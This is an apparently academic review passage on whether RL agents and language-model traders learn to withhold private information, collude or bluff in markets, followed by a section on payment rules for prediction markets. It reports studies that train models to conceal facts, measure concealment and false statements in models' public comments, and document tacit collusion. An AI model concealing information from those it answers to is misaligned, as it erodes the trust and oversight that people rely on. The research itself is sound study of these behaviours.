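Agents can also learn to hide information because the reward formula pays them to. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\, I(A;G\mid S),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and the second term measures how much the agent's actions $A$ reveal about its goal $G$ when an observer can see its current state $S$. A positive $\beta$ rewards openness, and a negative one rewards secrecy.

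On a small grid, the goal was in either the top left or the top right corner. With a negative $\beta$, the agent moved straight up for as long as it could before turning, which hid the goal without lengthening its route. A second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first, took about 30% longer to reach it than it did when the first agent was open about the goal.

In another game, the agent could pick up a key to the correct door, which revealed the goal, or hide the goal by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both doors. When Strouse and colleagues rewarded secrecy, the agent took the longer route from about half of its starting positions. Without that reward, it always took the shorter one, and the second agent beat or tied with it nearly every time. The first agent had trained alone, so it had never lost to a rival and had no reason to hide the goal other than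 the secrecy reward.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their models acted for clients, for example by negotiating a rent without revealing the tenant's budget. After each reply, another language model played the other party and tried to reconstruct the client's private facts. The reward was

$$R=U-0.5L.$$

Here $U$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reply advanced the client's task without weakening the client's position, and $L$ is the share of the private information that the other party could recover, with more weight on the more damaging facts. They trained three models with GRPO.

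| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Utility before | Utility after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

This reward can favour vague answers. A reply with $U=0.67$ that exposes three quarters of the weighted private information receives 0.295, while a less useful reply with $U=0.33$ that exposes nothing receives 0.33. Utility still rose for all three models. But when Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on story-writing instead, its leakage reward improved while its utility fell. They think this may reflect uninformative replies. Low leakage alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to conceal information skilfully.

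The models didn't seem to replace disclosure with lies. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them, with similar rates both times.

Qwen3-4B's leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher in a version that skipped the other party's attempt to infer the facts and instead compared replies directly with the list of secrets. Most of the improvement carried over to a different opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, although neither opponent learned during training.

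The Loyal Agents reward penalizes a model for leaking information, whether or not anyone uses that information against its client. Mitri and colleagues' robots were not penalized for leaks and lost points only when others crowded them out. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that competition can produce concealment, while the Loyal Agents study shows how effectively a developer can train a model to conceal information. To test whether language models learn secrecy from competition alone, researchers could remove the leakage penalty and reward the model only for the final deal it negotiates with an opponent that exploits whatever it learns.

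### From food and deals to forecasts

These experiments make it plausible that an agent rewarded for accuracy could learn to withhold information without being told to. They are weaker evidence of how likely that is, because the robots and negotiators earned nothing directly from a flash or a symbol, so they gave up no immediate reward by staying silent. A forecaster does give up immediate reward by withholding an improved forecast. In the coin market, Alice has to give up an average of 0.311 bits on her first move to earn 0.5 bits later. A learner that values later rewards at less than about 62% of present ones would do better to report at once, and even a patient learner would have to detect the gain through noisy outcomes.

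The conflict also has a different source. More robots at the food always meant more competition for space, but a forecaster whose information overlaps with its rivals' can earn more by reporting before they do. An agent that learned to hide food might learn to report promptly if it were rewarded by a market scoring rule and its evidence resembled everyone else's.

False signals are also riskier for forecasters than for agents in the negotiation game, which did not directly penalise misleading symbols. A proper scoring rule penalises a false forecast in expectation as soon as the agent makes it. A learning forecaster therefore has more reason to try staying silent than bluffing, unless its rivals are easy to fool.

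A forecasting agent's silence will be as hard to interpret as the negotiators' was. An agent that leaves the market price unchanged may be withholding evidence, may have none, or may never have learned to turn evidence into a probability. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two groups of identical agents on the same questions, showing one group's forecasts to rivals and sealing the other's until the last payment. If only the agents with visible forecasts held back, inability to forecast would be an unlikely explanation.

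## Do trading algorithms trained by reinforcement learning hold back on what they know?

In Kyle's market, an informed trader holds back by placing smaller orders than would earn it the most immediately. Researchers can calculate the most profitable order sizes from theory, so they can measure a trained trader's restraint more precisely than a robot's or negotiator's silence. They still have to work out what caused the restraint. In two detailed studies, trained traders often used less of their private information than competition should have led them to use, but seldom for the reasons in Kyle's theory.

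### Two traders who know the same thing

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with a new asset each period. The informed traders, usually two, all learn exactly what the asset will be worth and trade as in a single round of Kyle's model. The asset then pays out, and the next period's asset has an unrelated value.

The market differs from Kyle's in two ways. It includes investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. The market maker also tries to avoid being left with unsold stock. If there are many of these investors, the market maker sets the price mainly to balance buyers and sellers. If there are few, it sets the price close to its best estimate of the asset's value, as in Kyle's model.

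Let $\bar v$ be the usual value and $\lambda$ the price impact. Two competing traders each order $(v-\bar v)/3\lambda$. If they formed a cartel to maximise their joint profit, each would order $(v-\bar v)/4\lambda$. The smaller orders earn more in total because each trader's buying raises the price the other pays. But if one trader held back, the other could earn more that period by ordering more.

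The traders used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of how much it could expect to earn from every possible order $x$ in every situation $s$. A situation consisted of the current asset's value and the previous period's value and price. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. After earning a profit of $\pi$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, the trader updated one of them:

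$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\gamma\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\right].$$

The weight on new experience, $\alpha$, was 0.01, and the discount factor, $\gamma$, was 0.95. A trader usually placed the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as training went on. For each setting, the researchers simulated 1,000 separate markets, running each until no trader had changed its strategy for a million periods.

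Higher profits went with less informative prices. Profit was scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel's, and price informativeness was measured as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders.

### Holding back under threat

When noise was low and there were many price-based investors, the traders' profits reached about 0.75 on this scale, roughly 10% above the competitive level. If the price impact is fixed, two traders can earn that much by placing orders about an eighth smaller than they would if they were competing.

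The threat of more aggressive trading in the next period kept the orders small. Dou and colleagues forced one trader to order more for a single period. That trader gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both traders ordered more and both earned less than usual. The traders reacted the same way to a price change caused by noise if it was large enough. An extra noise order equal to 0.25% of a typical informed order had no effect, while extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period.

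The algorithms could learn this without understanding threats. Early in training, they all traded aggressively, which lowered their estimates of what aggressive orders would earn. Occasional experiments then showed that smaller orders did better after periods of moderate price movement. Small orders kept price movements moderate, so the pattern sustained itself. After a large price movement, the algorithms still estimated that aggressive orders would earn the most.

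Without the previous period's price, the traders couldn't learn this strategy, and their extra profit disappeared. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) also links such profits to memory, in a market where agents must trade a large position over many rounds. Baseline agents in that market stayed close to the competitive benchmark.

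This kind of restraint is strategic because it gives up profit now for more later. But it works by keeping rivals restrained, whereas Kyle's insider holds back so that the price doesn't reveal information he can still use in later rounds. Dou and colleagues' traders all know the asset's value already, and that knowledge is worthless once the period ends.

### Holding back after bad luck

When noise was high, the traders still earned more than the competitive profit, but without the threat of retaliation. When one trader was forced to order more, it gained and its rival didn't react. Both then went back to their usual orders. Dou and colleagues traced this restraint in ordering to a bias in how the traders learned.

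To illustrate the bias, suppose a cautious order always earns 1, while an aggressive order earns 3.2 or −0.8 with equal chance, an average of 1.2. A trader starts with correct estimates of both averages, considers only immediate profit, and updates an order's estimate by averaging it with each new result. If the aggressive order's first result is bad, its estimate falls to 0.2 and the trader switches to the cautious order. If the first result is good, the estimate rises to 2.2, but a bad result next would cut it to 0.7. A bad result in any of the first three attempts is enough to make the trader abandon the better order, and the chance of this is seven in eight.

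Good and bad luck have different effects because the trader keeps using an order that it overrates, which corrects the mistake, but stops using an order that it underrates. Bad luck affects aggressive orders most, since a larger order gains or loses more from the same random price movement. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, one bad result has little effect, but a long enough run of them still makes the trader stop using an order. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues describe the result as a kind of risk aversion and say that the traders under-react to their private information.

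The traders benefit from this mistake as long as they all make it, because everyone's smaller orders move the price less. High profits therefore don't prove that the traders learned well.

| | Low noise | High noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many price-based investors | Threat | Learning bias |
| Few price-based investors | Learning bias | Learning bias |

The bottom row is closest to Kyle's market, where competing traders adjust their orders to the amount of noise, so noise always hides much of what they do. Prices are then too unreliable to show whether a rival has traded aggressively, which also makes it hard for traders to learn which orders are best.

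A higher discount factor strengthens restraint that comes from the threat of punishment, because the traders give more weight to the future. It has little effect on restraint that comes from the learning bias.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling any of this collusion when the Wharton paper rules out agreement and intent. The word "withholding" needs similar care, because someone who saw only the orders and prices in the noisy market might conclude that the traders were guarding their information, even though secrecy earned them nothing.

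### Making one trader cheat in a copy of the market

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu tell such cases apart with an audit that copies a running market, including every agent's memory and all future random draws. In the copy, the audit forces one agent to deviate for one period, for example by placing the order with the highest immediate profit. Both versions then continue, and any difference in the rival's later behaviour must come from the deviation, apart from small inconsistencies in how language models run.

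If the rival becomes more aggressive and the deviation loses money, the agents are enforcing their restraint. The audit found punishment where it was expected, both in language models told to punish aggressive trading and in Q-learners playing a game where two firms set prices. When one firm cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm lost money.

The market was a repeated version of Kyle's, in which the asset had a new value each period and all the informed traders knew it. With two traders, and with the standard deviations of both value and noise at one, each trader's intensity is 0.71 in competition and 0.53 in a cartel, where their profit is 9/8 of the competitive level. These figures assume that the market maker keeps the pricing rule it would use under competition. In the Q-learning experiments, the market maker adjusted its rule to the orders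 it saw, which lowers the cartel's intensity to 0.50 per trader.

Forward-looking Q-learners traded at an intensity 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet in 600 markets, when one trader deviated, its rivals showed no measurable response, and the deviation raised its profit by 23% of a period's competitive profit. Myopic Q-learners, which later punishment can't deter, traded even less.

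The table converts these results into intensities. It also shows the share of the original uncertainty about the asset's value that someone could remove by watching the total order. This share is $B^2/(B^2+1)$ if the two traders' orders are proportional to the value and their combined intensity is $B$.

| | Intensity of each trader | Uncertainty removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition, in theory | 0.71 | 67% |
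| Cartel, in theory | 0.50 | 50% |
| Forward-looking Q-learners | 0.53 | 53% |
| Myopic Q-learners | 0.45 | 45% |
| Q-learners that also learn from orders they didn't place | 0.73 | 68% |

The myopic learners provide the clearest evidence of a mistake. They had no future reward to protect, yet they traded even less than a cartel would, which left their joint profit slightly below the cartel's.

The last row reports a direct test of the explanation. After each period, these learners also calculated what every other order would have earned and updated their estimates for those orders. The estimate for an unlucky order could then recover even if the learner had stopped placing it, and the restraint disappeared.

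Tran and Yu found that rivals reacted somewhat to deviations when noise was low, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. Their results therefore support Dou and colleagues' account of the learning bias more strongly than Dou and colleagues' account of the threat of retaliation.

### Language models that learn a fixed rule

Tran and Yu also trained small language models with GRPO by having copies of the same model trade against each other. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest, learned to place orders equal to the value shown in its prompt, which is an intensity of 1. In a market where the noise had a standard deviation of 2, this looked like an unusually strict cartel, because 1 is below both the competitive intensity of 1.41 and the cartel intensity of 1.06, and the model's profits were 1.15 times the competitive level.

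But the model's rival didn't respond to deviations, the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, and a version trained to ignore the future learned the same rule. In a separate run with half as much noise, a model again learned to place orders equal to the value, which is more aggressive than competitive trading in that market. By the formula above, adjusted for noise, this rule removes 50% of the uncertainty in the noisier market and 80% in the quieter one, so how secretive the model seems depends on how noisy the market is.

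The model stopped learning once it settled on this rule, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group is the same. The larger Qwen3-1.7B did not end up this way and traded at close to the competitive level.

Untrained models that didn't reason before answering had a related problem. When noise doubles, the most profitable order doubles too, but these models increased theirs by only about 2% to 27%. As a result, the same pair of models could appear highly competitive in one market and trade less than a cartel would in another. GPT-5.5, which did reason, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

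Tran and Yu found that a model learned to hold back when it was punished for large orders. They trained it against a program that placed cartel-sized orders but responded to large orders with three periods of aggressive trading. By the end of training, the forward-looking versions triggered this punishment in about 1% of periods or fewer, compared with 4% to 11% for myopic versions. When two copies of a forward-looking model then traded with each other, they stayed close to the cartel's trading intensity, even though neither had learned to punish the other and either could have gained by ordering more.

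### Agents learn only what they readily try

The price-setting game shows why a profitable strategy can go undiscovered. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all periods. A deep enough price cut in reply would have stopped the undercutting for ten periods. This price war would have cost the model 27% of a period's competitive profit, but would still have earned it about 5% more over an episode than the best alternative.

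The models did not learn to use the price war in any of the nine training runs. In about 40,000 replies to undercutting, they tried it only 5 to 23 times per run. They learned to copy the rival's last price instead. When two copies of the same trained model were then paired, this copying was enough to punish a 10% price cut in four of the nine runs, although nothing in training had rewarded the models for deterring anyone.

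The researchers then replaced one reply in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war. The model learned to use price wars in all four runs, though in most runs it did so only in situations like those where a war had been forced. Q-learners, which try every price at random, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

This is another reason to expect forecasters to learn withholding more easily than bluffing. A model that can see the market price can withhold its evidence by repeating that price, and models readily copy numbers from their prompts. When Tran and Yu added an unexplained "reference price" to the pricing prompt, even the untrained Qwen3-0.6B opened with exactly that price in 51% of games. To discover bluffing, a model would have to report a probability that contradicts its evidence and then profit from correcting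 it, and it may almost never do this by chance.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on what models write about their strategies. In the pricing game, untrained open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

### Information that lasts for many rounds

Neither study tests whether agents delay using information. In both, an asset's value matters for only one period and every informed trader knows it, so they can't save the information for later or keep it from an informed rival.

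Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, trained one informed trader in a market where the asset's true value stayed fixed for 20 rounds. Either two or twenty market makers learned alongside it. After 1,000 training episodes, they tested the agents with an opening price 30% above or below the true value.

In the main version, the trader's order had to be a multiple of the gap between value and price, and the market makers had to move the price in proportion to the total order. The agents learned only how large these multiples should be. Prices moved gradually to the true value, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents had recovered the pattern in Kyle's model.

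Kyle's patient trader would take about 10 of the 20 rounds, on average, to close half the gap, while a myopic one would do so in the first round. In the experiment, closing half the gap took 2.4 to 3.6 rounds with 20 market makers and 0.5 to 1.5 with two, so the information came out much faster than it would with patient trading.

But this doesn't mean the trader was impatient, because the speed also depends on how strongly market makers react to orders. With twenty market makers, each unit ordered moved the price by 2.3 to 2.9 cents, whereas Kyle's formula for continuous trading gives about 0.45 for this much noise. The market makers had little reason to set accurate prices, because their reward depended on how their quotes compared with the average quote, not on the asset's value. To test for withholding, researchers would have to compare the trader's intensity in each round with the most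 profitable intensity against those market makers.

The required form of the orders also prevented bluffing as long as the multiple was positive, because the trader then always bought an underpriced asset and sold an overpriced one. When Cheridito and colleagues let the agents choose any order and any quote, prices no longer moved reliably towards the true value. In one version with twenty market makers, the informed trader pushed the price down towards the lowest level the simulation allowed, whether the asset was initially overpriced or underpriced. The researchers attribute this to the trader exploiting predictable opponents and the artificial price limits, although pushing an underpriced asset even lower looks like bluffing.

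## Do language models in prediction markets withhold their signals?

A trader can save information for later only if it stays useful and rivals don't already have it. Galanis created these conditions for language models in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Models with different private facts take turns trading under LMSR, and in half of the markets they can also post public comments, where any of them could reveal what it knows in one sentence.

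### Three traders and three facts

In the market, three traders predict whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million next quarter. The answer depends on whether sales in countries A, B and C will each exceed 1 million. Each country's sales have a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the others. All three traders know the rules, and together they always know enough to work out the answer.

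| Version | Each trader knows | The answer is yes if | Actual facts | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All true | Yes |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | A and B true, C false | No |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All true | Yes |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All true | No |

The traders move in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each gets one, two or three turns. Each starts with £1,000. Under some prompts, their goal is to maximise their expected payoff from the current round only. Under others, it is to maximise the total over all rounds, and they are told to consider how a trade will affect other traders' beliefs. Each model can also leave private notes for its later turns, so it could carry out a plan over several turns.

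Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with twelve teams drawn from eight models, ranging from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. The same teams took part in a second wave of 1,728 markets, this time knowing the findings from the first wave. In April, Galanis added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The longer markets give traders a reason to wait. Suppose the easy version opens at 0.5 and lasts six rounds. If everyone reports honestly on their first turn, trader 1 expects to earn £13, trader 2 £22 and trader 3 £35. If trader 1 reveals nothing until round 4, after the other two have reported honestly, it expects to earn £35 instead of £13.

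In the medium and hard versions, trader 1 can profit immediately without revealing its own fact. Anyone who knows the rules can work out that the chance of all three facts being true is one in eight, so trader 1 can move the price from 0.5 to 0.125 in round 1 and expect to earn £32. Revealing its fact in round 4 earns another £17 on average, for a total of £49, compared with £41 for an honest report in round 1.

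In a three-round market, nobody can gain by waiting, because each trader has only one turn.

### Did prices reach the answer?

Galanis counted a market as successful if its final price was within 0.1 of the right answer.

| Version | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 69% | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 69% | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 44% | 44% | 51% |
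| Very hard | 19% | 22% | 17% |

The April models did better in every version except the very hard one, where they mostly became more cautious. Sixty-six percent of their markets ended close to 0.5, compared with 38% for all the January teams, and the share that ended confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%.

The very hard version is difficult because traders have to learn from a price that doesn't move. Trader 1 knows that B and C are true but doesn't know whether A is, and the answer depends on A, so it sets the price at 0.5. It would have set the price at 0 if B and C were both false, so everyone can infer that at least one of them is true. Trader 2, who knows whether A and C are true, also chooses 0.5. If C were false, trader 2 could have inferred that B was true and worked out the answer, so C must be true. Trader 3 already knows that A and B are true and can now conclude that the answer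 is no. Few teams managed this, although Galanis points out that the puzzle is well known and that each model could describe it fairly accurately when asked.

These failures aren't good evidence of withholding, because the final price should still be right when agents delay strategically. Three-round markets, where agents can't gain by delaying, also did about as badly as longer ones. In the hard version, the January teams' average squared error was 0.39 with three rounds, 0.32 with six and 0.33 with nine. A constant price of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25.

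The medium and hard versions differ only in trader 3's fact. In the medium version, trader 3 can tell from its own fact that the answer is no, but in the hard version it has to infer the other two facts from earlier trades or comments. The April models succeeded in every medium market but in only about half of the hard ones, which suggests that they had trouble learning from each other.

The path of prices is better evidence about withholding than the final price. In the easy and medium versions, the more capable January teams closely followed the prices that honest, myopic traders would set. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.75 in the easy version reveals its fact to anyone who can do the arithmetic, whatever it writes in its comment.

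### What the traders wrote

When traders could comment, their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments averaged 40. The private note was longer 94% of the time. Galanis calls this gap "information hoarding", but traders have an innocent reason to write more in their notes, which are their only record of their earlier reasoning.

A more direct measure looks at what the comments revealed. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each one truthfully stated the trader's private fact, left it out or stated the opposite. Galanis then estimated how the odds of concealment, meaning leaving the fact out or lying about it, varied between markets. (If half of all comments conceal something, doubling the odds raises that share to two thirds.)

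Telling traders to maximise their total profit had almost no effect. The estimated odds of concealment differed by about 1% between the two prompts, and the margin of error allows a difference of no more than about 17%. The difference in length between private and public messages changed by less than two words.

Concealment was more common in the harder versions of the problem than in the easy one. Its odds were 3.3 times as high in the medium version, 2.5 times in the hard version and 3.9 times in the very hard version. The pattern doesn't follow the incentive closely, because the medium and hard markets are identical before the traders learn their facts.

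### The last turn

Traders withheld their signals most in round 1 and noticeably less in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible final rounds. This looks like what a strategic trader would do, but the pattern also appeared in rounds 3 and 6 of nine-round markets, when the end was still some way off.

Each trader's last turn provides a better test. After that turn, a trader's payout depends only on the shares it holds and the outcome, so revealing its fact can't reduce that payout. In a six-round market, trader 1 takes its last turn in round 4 and trader 2 in round 5. If they had been hiding their facts to protect later profits, they should have become more open then.

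The table converts Galanis's estimates into odds of concealment, with trader 1's first turn in each market length set to 1.

| | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trader 1, six rounds | 1.00 | 0.76 | none |
| Trader 2, six rounds | 0.69 | 0.87 | none |
| Trader 3, six rounds | 0.50 | 0.60 | none |
| Trader 1, nine rounds | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trader 2, nine rounds | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
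| Trader 3, nine rounds | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Only trader 1 became more open over time, and the change was clear only in six-round markets, where it was modest. Traders 2 and 3 were, if anything, more guarded on their last turn than on their first.

Trader 3 always moves in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so traders may appear more open in those rounds because whoever moves third reveals more. Galanis acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this from a habit of treating multiples of three as possible final rounds. Neither explanation involves traders planning around their remaining turns.

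Comparing markets of different lengths addresses the objection that a strategic trader has no reason to reveal its signal on its last turn, where honesty earns it nothing extra. In a three-round market, every turn is a trader's last, whereas traders in rounds 1 to 3 of a longer market will trade again. If traders withheld signals to protect later profits, they should have done so more often in the longer markets. Galanis's estimates show almost no difference between markets for the same round number.

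Models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to conceal their signals slightly less in six- and nine-round markets, and more in three-round markets, where concealment couldn't benefit them. The opposite would be expected if more capable models were better at withholding signals when it benefits them.

Galanis reproduces part of a six-round market from the easy version, in which a trader loses track of its own turns. Trader 1 knew that fact A was true, which gave yes a 75% chance. It bought shares until the price reached 0.995, wrongly reasoning in private that this was still below its estimate of 0.75. By that estimate, the purchase would lose £65 on average, while stopping at 0.75 would have earned £13. In public, the trader said only that yes was more likely than the price suggested.

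In round 4, its last turn, the same trader still estimated a 75% chance, although the price was almost £1. It kept shares that it could have sold for about £534, though by its own estimate they were worth only about £400. It again left its fact out of its comment, and it wrote in its private note that it would "preserve optionality for rounds 5 and 6", although it had no more turns. One market can't represent thousands, but this one shows how a model can write about strategy without a workable plan.

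On average, the first trader lost £58, the second lost £100, and the third gained £20. Among the eight January models, only Gemini 3 Flash made money overall. Most of them would have done better not trading at all, so they are unlikely to have found a profitable schedule for revealing their facts.

### Why might a model keep its fact private?

The prompts may have encouraged secrecy independently of the payment rule. They described each trader's fact as private information shared only with that trader, and warned that others might try to manipulate prices. A model could have read this as a request for confidentiality. The comment field required only a brief explanation that the model wanted everyone to know, so leaving the fact out didn't break any instruction.

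In the second wave, traders read in their prompts that earlier comments had not affected accuracy and that more capable groups had earned lower individual profits. The prompts also listed everyone's capability scores. The odds of concealment rose to 2.4 times their previous level, and the gap between private and public messages grew by 15 words.

Later profits alone can't explain this increase, because the odds also doubled in three-round markets. They rose slightly more in longer markets, by a factor of 2.2 with six rounds and 2.6 with nine, but these differences could be due to chance. The traders may have concluded that comments were useless, or the talk of scores and profits may have made them more competitive. Galanis also ran these markets after the first wave instead of randomly assigning the new prompt during it.

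The judge's labels add some uncertainty. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also traded in several of the teams, so it sometimes graded its own comments. It counted any comment that left out the private fact as withholding, even if the model that wrote it just tends to write vaguely. A false comment could also be a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive.

Models sometimes keep disagreements to themselves even when they share a goal. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied teams of models that had to combine their clues to find a correct answer. In each round, the researchers compared what a model told the team with what it answered when asked privately. They counted a model as withholding if its previous private answer differed from the majority's but it then publicly agreed with them.

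Mansuri and colleagues also worked out when this prevents a team from correcting a wrong majority. Let $c$ be the rate of withholding, $a$ the chance that a model that publicly gives in also changes its private answer, and $\gamma$ the net rate at which models that see disagreement move towards the right answer. In their model, a small correct minority can grow only if

$$c<\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

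With $\gamma=0.6$ and $a=0.5$, for example, a team can recover only if its members withhold their disagreement less than 55% of the time.

In the experiments, telling models to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Models that reason before answering also revealed evidence that supported their own answer and kept contrary evidence private. None of the models was competing against a rival, so withholding alone doesn't establish a profit motive.

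The two sets of results are consistent, because Mansuri and colleagues' models responded to direct instructions about how open to be, while Galanis's models received no such instructions. In the strategic prompt, Galanis told traders to maximise their total profit and consider how their trades would affect others' beliefs, but didn't mention secrecy. The models would have had to work out for themselves that secrecy could help. They also hadn't learned this from rewards, because Galanis didn't train them on their profits.

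Galanis analysed comments only from the January models. The newer models in the April markets reached the right price more often in three of the four versions, but these results don't show whether they were more or less open about their facts.

### Other markets with language-model traders

Language models can turn private information into profit when the task is simpler. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other in a parimutuel market, where the winners share the pool. Theory predicts that the difference between two agents' rates of wealth growth equals the difference in their information:

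$$G_a-G_b=I_a-I_b.$$

Qian elicited the agents' probabilities for different sets of signals and calculated the growth that betting those probabilities would produce. The prediction was accurate to within 0.046 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

In a live market with 40 rounds, three agents observed the same bit. One always saw it correctly, and the other two saw it wrongly 10% and 25% of the time. The best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

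These agents had no reason to withhold their signals. They all bet at the same time, the market paid out after each round, and the next round brought a new signal, so a signal saved from one round would have been worthless in the next.

Qian also tested a pair of perfect complements. One signal was a random coin flip and the other showed whether the flip matched the answer, so neither was useful alone. A single copy of the model that saw both signals recovered about 90% of the information. This doesn't conflict with Galanis's result, because Galanis's traders had the harder task of usually having to infer the missing facts from prices. Together, the results suggest that models can have more trouble inferring facts from each other's trades than combining facts they already have.

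Traders may also stay out of a market because their money can earn more elsewhere. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gave language-model traders the same amount of information about events that would resolve in either four days or two years. They put 75% of their wealth into the short markets but only 17% into the long ones. When the long markets paid interest on open positions, that 17% rose to 62%. So a trader who doesn't trade on a distant event may only be unwilling to tie up money, but an observer who saw only the price could think the trader was withholding information.

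Other experiments provide less evidence about withholding because the traders had no private signals. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, each trader's prompt contained only the question, the options and current prices. Some traders had instructions to bet against the truth, and one version of these traders skipped bets once the price of the true outcome passed a threshold. The skipping came from a fixed rule outside the model, so it isn't evidence that models learn to time their trades.

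*Machine Spirits* (2026) placed six models in a market for 50 periods and had them forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. The models could see past prices and their own earlier forecasts, but had no private information to withhold. According to Galanis's summary, more advanced models adapted to less sophisticated ones and exploited them. This is a reason not to assume that newer models will plan as poorly as the January models did.

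Galanis's design would be a good way to test this. Researchers could give newer models the same facts in three-round and nine-round markets and compare their first turns. If the models were withholding for profit, their round 1 comments should be more guarded in the longer markets, and their price moves should reveal less about each trader's fact.

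## Which payment rules bring prompt disclosure, and what do they cost?

The language models tested so far have been poor at profiting from secrecy. A sponsor can also leave them little to gain from it by choosing a payment rule that removes any one of the three conditions for withholding, but this requires more money, more time or the loss of some information.

Ban judges a payment rule by whether agents report honestly, whether they eventually disclose everything they know, whether they strictly prefer to do so at once, and whether the sponsor's loss is limited. Ban uses proofs rather than trials to assess the ordinary market scoring rule and three replacements. The table gives Ban's verdicts and adds a column on free riders, who collect money without contributing information.

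| Payment rule | Honest | Full disclosure | Prompt | Limited loss | Pays free riders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market scoring rule | Not always | Yes | Not always | Yes | No |
| Everyone gets the final forecast's score | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Each agent gets only its lowest score | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Early forecasts carry more weight | Almost always | Yes | Almost always | Yes | A little |

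### One score for everyone

Under the first replacement, every participant receives the score of the last forecast before the outcome. Nobody loses by informing the others, because they all want that forecast to be as accurate as possible.

Suppose the sponsor of the two-coin market, where the event is that both coins land heads, pays Alice and Bob each the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. Each then earns 0.811 bits on average, whether Alice reports first or last. She no longer gains by waiting, but she has no reason to hurry either. If the sponsor instead paid everyone for the forecast's average accuracy over the life of the question, each day of silence would lower Alice's pay, though Ban doesn't analyse this version.

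The sponsor now pays 1.62 bits for information that would have cost 0.811 under the ordinary rule. A third participant with no coin could collect another 0.811 by repeating the current forecast, and so could every participant with no coin after that. Ban points out that refusing to pay for repeated forecasts would make things worse, because people with no information would change the forecast slightly to look informed.

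According to Ban, Conitzer proposed a similar group reward for a sponsor that asks agents for their evidence instead of a probability. If the sponsor paid each agent for what its evidence is worth alone, it would pay repeatedly for the same information, as it does with separate scores, and an agent with unique evidence might earn no more than one whose evidence others also hold. Each agent would also have an incentive to submit the others' evidence as its own. Ban doubts that experts would cooperate with such a scheme, because they can't risk going on record with a forecast that isn't their best judgement.

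### One report each

Ban's second replacement scores each of an agent's reports as a market scoring rule would, but pays only the lowest score. A second report can lower the agent's pay but never raise it, so the agent reports once. It reports honestly because it has no later payment to protect.

Agents still choose when to report, and Alice still earns more by reporting after Bob, so she waits. An expert who receives one signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday would also stay silent until Tuesday. If the expert did report on Sunday, the public would never hear about Tuesday's signal, because reporting it could only reduce the expert's pay.

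The rule costs the sponsor no more than an ordinary market, but it works only if the sponsor can verify identities, because otherwise an agent can make its second report from a second account.

### More pay for early forecasts

Ban prefers the third replacement, a time-discounted score. A trader who at time $t$ replaces a forecast made at time $t'$ receives

$$k(t)\,S(r_{\text{new}},x)-k(t')\,S(r_{\text{old}},x),$$

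where the weight $k$ falls over time and the score $S$ is never positive. The logarithmic score meets this requirement, and the Brier score does once the sponsor subtracts one from it.

Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed a version in which both scores carry the same weight. The $i$th trade earns

$$\delta^{\,i-1}\left[S(r_{\text{new}},x)-S(r_{\text{old}},x)\right],$$

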